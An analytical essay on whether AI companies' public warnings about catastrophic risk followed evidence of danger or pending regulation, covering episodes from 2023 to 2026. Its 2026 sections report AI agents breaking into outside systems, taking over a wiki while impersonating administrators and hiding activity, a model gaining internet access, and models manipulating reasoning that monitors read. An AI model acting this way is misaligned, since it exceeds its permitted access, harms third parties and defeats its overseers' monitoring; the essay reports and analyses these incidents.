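Researchers' estimates of how bad the harm from AI could be have not clearly fallen, and firms kept adding the most serious dangers to their frameworks. Expected dates for powerful AI moved closer, at least up to 2023, which is a reason for more concern. People inside OpenAI may have become more confident that engineers can prevent a catastrophe, but independent evidence does not support this, since Bengio and colleagues found that safety testing was becoming less reliable.

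It is harder to tell whether informed people lost faith in regulation. None of these surveys covered researchers' views on licensing. Altman and Jack Clark said they had become more doubtful about regulation, but the employees who supported SB 1047 thought compulsory testing was practical.

The belief that most plausibly weakened is that one firm can make the world safer by holding back while its rivals continue. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wrote this doubt into their frameworks, although it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling. A firm that sincerely has this doubt has more reason to want rules that bind every firm. Anthropic kept asking for binding rules in 2025, but OpenAI mostly asked for voluntary ones.

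## Whether public warnings followed dangerous capabilities or pending rules

Firms' statements should follow bills if the firms were acting strategically, and new models and accidents if their beliefs had changed. A simple trend line can't separate these explanations, because models improved, revenues grew and legislators drafted costlier rules over the same years.

A small model shows the difficulty:

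yearly change in warnings = *a* × (rise in evidence of danger) − *b* × (rise in regulatory stakes)

Suppose the evidence of danger and the stakes of pending rules both rise by one point a year, while warnings fall by one point. Executives may ignore the evidence and warn slightly less as rules approach (*a* = 0, *b* = 1). Or the evidence may alarm them a great deal, while the approaching rules have an even stronger effect in keeping them quiet (*a* = 3, *b* = 4). Both accounts fit perfectly, and ten more years of the same trend would not distinguish them. But in a year when the evidence rises by a point and the stakes don't change, warnings stay level on the first account and rise by three points on the second. The useful episodes are therefore those in which one cause changed without the other.

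### Seven episodes

In the table, new evidence of danger means a model, test or accident that made catastrophic harm look more likely. A rule counts as near and costly if legislators were close to adopting a specific text that would have restricted or penalised frontier firms.

| Episode | New evidence of danger | Rule near and costly | Political audience | What speakers said | Explanation that fits |
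|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Yes: GPT-4 | In the EU, not in the US | Worried | Warned of extinction; OpenAI asked for US licences but lighter EU duties | All three; the gap between the US and EU favours strategy |
| AI Act talks, late 2023 | Little in public | Yes | Alarmed at Bletchley, protective of industry in Paris | France signed the warning and opposed binding rules | Strategy |
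| SB 1047, summer 2024 | Little in public | Yes | Divided | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill; Anthropic and Musk gave it cautious support | Strategy for OpenAI, but not for Anthropic |
| US election, late 2024 | Little | Less likely federally; still possible in the states | Turning against regulation | Calls for licensing did not return | Setting |
| DeepSeek and Paris, early 2025 | Mostly about rivals | EU duties due in August | Keen on investment | Stressed China and opportunity | Setting, or changed belief about rivals |
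| Biological safeguards, May 2025 | Yes | EU duties due in August; no federal rule | Friendly to industry | Firms described the danger in technical documents, but Altman did not raise it in the Senate | Changed belief for the safeguards, setting for the speeches |
| Autumn 2026 | Yes, a great deal | Under negotiation in Congress | Alarmed public, reluctant president | Called for a slowdown and compulsory rules | Changed belief, or strategy in the form of a hedge |

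The AI Act talks and SB 1047 give the strongest support to the strategic account, in which firms adjusted their public warnings in response to pending rules. In both cases, a costly rule was close to adoption without any comparable public shock about the danger. But SB 1047 also shows the account's limits, because Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite sides on the bill even though they had much the same public evidence.

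The argument about China predates DeepSeek's R1. Altman published an op-ed about a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI while SB 1047 was before the legislature, and Fortune (2024) covered it in July 2024, six months before R1 was released.

In May 2025, two firms added safeguards as evidence of AI's biological dangers grew, even though the US government was losing interest in regulating AI. This is hard to explain if firms respond only to pending legislation.

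### Awkward cases

What firms said after the 2024 election does not fit the strategic account well. President Trump's victory made a federal licensing law much less likely, so asking for one should again have carried little risk, as it did in early 2023, but firms did not resume asking. A defender of the account could reply that state legislators kept introducing bills, so it is not clear that the firms had less at stake in regulation.

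Another reply is that the requests now had a different price. In the earlier worked example, a firm earned goodwill worth 5 by calling for a remote rule. If the people in power dislike such calls, the goodwill might be −3. With the other numbers unchanged, the firm's gain from calling for the rule becomes:

−3 + 0.05 × (10 − 40) = −4.5

The firm keeps quiet even though the rule is a remote prospect. The strategic account can explain this if displeasing the audience counts as a disadvantage to the firm. But it then becomes harder to test, because it predicts almost the same statements as the explanation based on setting.

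What OpenAI knew privately is a problem for the changed-belief account. In mid-2023, its researchers got the first results that made them confident they could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls spending that night at the office with a colleague, absorbing the thought that they would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" and wondering how to alert people (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote this three years later, when the company had reason to present its concern as long-standing. But if he is right, OpenAI gained alarming evidence within months of Altman's Senate testimony and then asked for less regulation.

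Altman's stated worry seems to have declined in those years. In a March 2024 interview, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that losing control of AI was "not my top worry right now", but that he had worried about it more at times and might again, TweakTown reported. In July 2025, according to News From The States, he considered loss of control possible but very unlikely, and was more concerned that people would come to depend on AI without noticing.

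Neither occasion was a hearing on a bill, so the remarks are better evidence of a real change than his Senate testimony. But the change may have been small. Even in the interview, quoted by Fortune (2023), where he described the worst case as "lights-out for all of us", he said accidental misuse worried him more in the short term.

The change in setting does not easily explain 2026 either. The same president was in office and still resisted a slowdown, yet OpenAI asked for compulsory rules. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that in August Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on technology, mocked Anthropic's proposals in almost the same words Senator Cruz had used a year earlier. The audience had changed in Congress and among the public, but much less in the White House.

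### The warnings of 2026

The events of 2026 came after most of the arguments about the firms' motives, so they test those arguments more fairly than episodes the critics already knew about.

Some warnings preceded the year's accidents. In January, Amodei published a 38-page essay on the "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). At the New Delhi summit in February, Altman said early superintelligence might be a couple of years away and called for a global body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*). He had dropped that request in 2025. No government was close to creating such a body, so OpenAI risked little by asking for it.

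When OpenAI published a set of policy ideas that April, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called them "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", as quoted by Fortune (2026). Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* contrasted Altman's praise for the democratic process with OpenAI's record of fighting the bills legislatures produced.

By mid-July the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published proposals for regulating frontier AI. It is hard to tell from the timing whether dangerous capabilities or the prospect of new rules prompted them, because both had just increased together again. A July edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that fear of cyberattacks had led Washington to restrict or delay access to frontier models twice that summer, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. After such events,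 a firm might want rules because it fears cyberattacks, or because it can plan around a written standard more easily than around officials' unpredictable decisions.

OpenAI and Anthropic then both disclosed accidents in which their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Around the same time, a Chinese company released Kimi K3, a model of roughly frontier ability whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) treats both the disclosures and the release as shocks that made the summer's proposals more urgent.

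In early 2025, OpenAI used DeepSeek, a strong, free Chinese model, as an argument against state rules. Eighteen months later, it asked for compulsory rules despite Kimi K3, another strong, free Chinese model. Chinese competition alone therefore can't explain OpenAI's position in either year. The accidents, a large advance in capability and the start of government intervention were new in 2026.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. A few days later, it asked California to add rules to SB 53. On 23 August, the podcaster David Senra released an interview in which Sam Altman worried about a few people or companies controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026). TechRadar understood him to say that governments should not regulate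 AI and that he preferred liberty to the possibility of safety, though he was also concerned that AI might escape human control. That reading is probably too strong, since his company had just asked California for more rules. Still, an observer who relied on a single statement from that week could easily have classified OpenAI as either for or against regulation.

### September and after

The evidence of danger then grew quickly. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that researchers also found that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, an incident the company had not disclosed. By then, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its human researchers worked.

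In his essay, published on 6 September, Pachocki argued that OpenAI could rely less and less on its main method of checking models, reading their written reasoning, partly because models were getting better at manipulating that reasoning and could now do more without it. He wrote that no laboratory had solved the problems of alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He expected voluntary slowdowns and wanted "widely mandated safety bars".

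This account of a changed belief is more specific than the one Altman gave in 2025, because it identifies the method that is failing and the reasons. But Kahn points out a tension, because Pachocki also thinks the best argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence.

Three days later, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". The same day, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) issued a letter about the company's rogue agents, which may have impersonated the wiki's administrators and used anonymity tools to conceal their activity. OpenAI was therefore responding to its own evidence while under direct political pressure, and the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

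That weekend, Altman backed Amodei's call to "pace the frontier". On 14 September he welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI need not wait for one, or for an exemption from antitrust law, before working on shared industry standards. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman named two ways AI could go very badly. He also said OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before any training run that it expects to raise capability significantly. Earlier frameworks had concentrated on finished models.

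ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the executives called for a slowdown after Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher, resigned. Coxon had accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, and publicity may have influenced the executives as much as the models did. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) quotes him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Both men gave up well-paid jobs, so their warnings cost them income, but they were judging their employers' conduct as well as the danger itself.

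OpenAI's second pause was larger than the first. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because one had gained limited access to the internet, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026). Both pauses followed containment failures, as the changed-belief account predicts, and neither coincided with a vote on a bill. But a company whose software has just broken into someone else's computers also has legal reasons to stop and check. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI took its recent failures seriously, but weaker evidence about its view of extinction risk.

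In November, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research (METR, 2026). METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

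That report was published two months after the September warnings, so its publication could not have caused them. But Anthropic's staff could see much of the acceleration as it happened, and METR judged that the company's own August risk report had understated the acceleration. An outsider who dates evidence by publication will therefore sometimes think a firm spoke before it had grounds to, when the firm had waited.

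### Who supported a binding rule

A warning is stronger evidence of belief if the speaker also accepts a rule that would be expensive to obey.

| Speaker | Message in 2026 | Support for a binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Civilisation-level damage is possible; slow down | Yes: a federal agency able to block a model's release |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Cyber and biological dangers are close | Perhaps later: voluntary reviews that could become compulsory |
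| Altman, OpenAI | AI could go very badly; slow down | In general terms, with industry standards starting first |
| Lehane, OpenAI | Capabilities may outrun institutions | Yes: compulsory national rules, but no named bill in Congress |
| Pachocki, OpenAI | Nobody is prepared for what is coming | Yes: compulsory safety bars, with few details |
| Senator Sanders and Representative Casar | Superintelligence is too dangerous to build | Yes: a ban |
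| Presidents Trump and Xi | Some "joint guardrails" are necessary | No |

Amodei's is the clearest case among the firms. He compared the agency he wanted to the one that regulates American aviation. In September he added that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, whether or not legislation passed. Altman called this a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such access would make it much harder for a firm to hide bad test results, so the promise will be informative if evaluators report that they received it.

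In July, Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and could deny uncertified ones access to models and markets. He wrote that it could guard against "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Like his 2023 proposal, this one was ambitious and far from adoption.

OpenAI's September request was more closely tied to actual legislation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to act before it adjourned and endorsed four California bills awaiting the governor's decision, the stage SB 1047 had reached in September 2024. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

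By Lehane's own description, though, these bills would mostly burden others. SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent assessors, AB 1405 regulates AI auditors, and AB 1864 makes companies that synthesise genes screen their orders. SB 1119 would bind OpenAI directly, but it is about protecting children who use companion chatbots. OpenAI gave up much less by supporting these bills than it would have by supporting SB 1047.

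Two other requests in the same post would place a greater burden on OpenAI. The company wanted independent assessment of frontier models to be compulsory, preferably under federal law. It also wanted a duty to notify an organisation when a model, during development or testing, had circumvented the organisation's security and accessed or altered its protected systems. That duty would have covered an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

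Lehane also listed SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI had supported. The company's record was less consistent than this list suggests, since OpenAI had sought a voluntary alternative to SB 53's requirements and welcomed the RAISE Act after legislators had agreed to weaken it.

Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that OpenAI wanted more rules in California as a "regulatory moat" against competitors. In his post, Lehane partly answers this by exempting start-ups and warning against using safety policy to restrict open models. A more plausible motive is that the firms were hedging against Washington's improvised restrictions and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems, according to Reason (2026), in *Bernie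 Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

The strategic account predicted this kind of hedging, so the events of 2026 do not refute it. But a firm that only wanted to appear cooperative did not need to stop its most important training runs, and Amodei's proposal to let officials block a release is a substantial restriction.

### What governments said in 2026

At Bletchley, governments gave strong warnings but made few commitments. The Trump administration did the reverse, restricting particular models because it feared what they could do while publicly opposing anything like a drug regulator for AI. Axios reported that officials privately admitted a completely hands-off policy was untenable. The same president and party had been in power since early 2025, so an election can't explain the intervention. The simplest explanation is new evidence about cyberattacks, which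 affected government policy well before it affected the president's statements.

In November, President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that he gave no details. In its account, China referred to keeping AI "always under human control". In September, Amodei had listed possible guardrails, starting with the easiest: a ban on uses such as making biological weapons, then agreed testing before release, then a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. In their public remarks, the two presidents committed to none of these. The talks are evidence that AI risk had returned to the diplomatic agenda, but calling for "guardrails" without specifying them does not bind either government to act.

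### Did stock-market listings soften the message?

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, which could push them to say either more or less about AI risk. Investors may dislike hearing that a product could kill everyone. But US law requires a company that lists its shares to describe the material risks to its business, and shareholders can sue if it leaves them out.

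Executives softened their claims that AI would replace workers as the filings approached. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* collected examples in June. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman had predicted earlier in the year that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, and later stressed that he had said "tasks", not "jobs". Gizmodo links the change to local opposition to data centres and to AI's unpopularity, citing an NBC poll in which 26 per cent of people viewed AI positively. Microsoft has been publicly listed for decades, so a coming listing can't be the whole reason.

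The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI called for binding rules while it and Anthropic were preparing to go public. On 12 September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of the work required on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Delay can be a costly signal for a company that needs a great deal of capital, but it can also be ordinary prudence, because frightened investors may pay less for shares. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reported that fear of AI disasters had grown in the preceding days.

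Anthropic went ahead with its filing, and the disclosure rules probably made the company more candid. In an amendment of 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it told investors that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy, "based on what we expect from future models". This was more specific than the general warnings about risk that appear in almost every such document. The listing therefore gives little support to the idea that firms hid catastrophic risk to please investors, though legal duty explains the disclosure at least as well as conscience does.

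### Limits of the test and a better design

Seven episodes is a very small sample, and someone who already knows what happened can choose dates that fit the explanation they prefer. For example, the new-evidence column would change if the early 2025 episode began with the International AI Safety Report instead of DeepSeek.

Flexible explanations are a bigger problem. Suppose each of the three is loose enough to fit a typical episode 70 per cent of the time, even if it is false. The chance that a given false explanation fits at least six of the seven is:

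7 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3 + 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.33

If the three succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them does that well is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent. A good fit to this table is therefore weak evidence for an explanation unless that explanation also ruled out some outcome in advance.

Researchers could do better by choosing the episodes before reading any statements. They might include every bill with penalties for frontier developers that passes a legislative chamber, every model that triggers stricter safeguards, and every disclosed case of a model escaping its test environment, along with some randomly chosen months with none of these events. For each episode, they would collect everything a fixed list of people said in the 30 days before and after, then remove dates and the names of models and bills from the statements.

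Coders would read these passages in random order and score how severe the speaker considered the danger and, separately, how binding a rule the speaker supported. Another team, which had not seen the statements, would rate the new evidence and the regulatory stakes. Coders could still identify some passages, since nearly all of them would recognise an attack by rogue agents. The researchers would also need internal test results, perhaps from lawsuits, to establish when a firm first knew about a danger rather than when it told the public.
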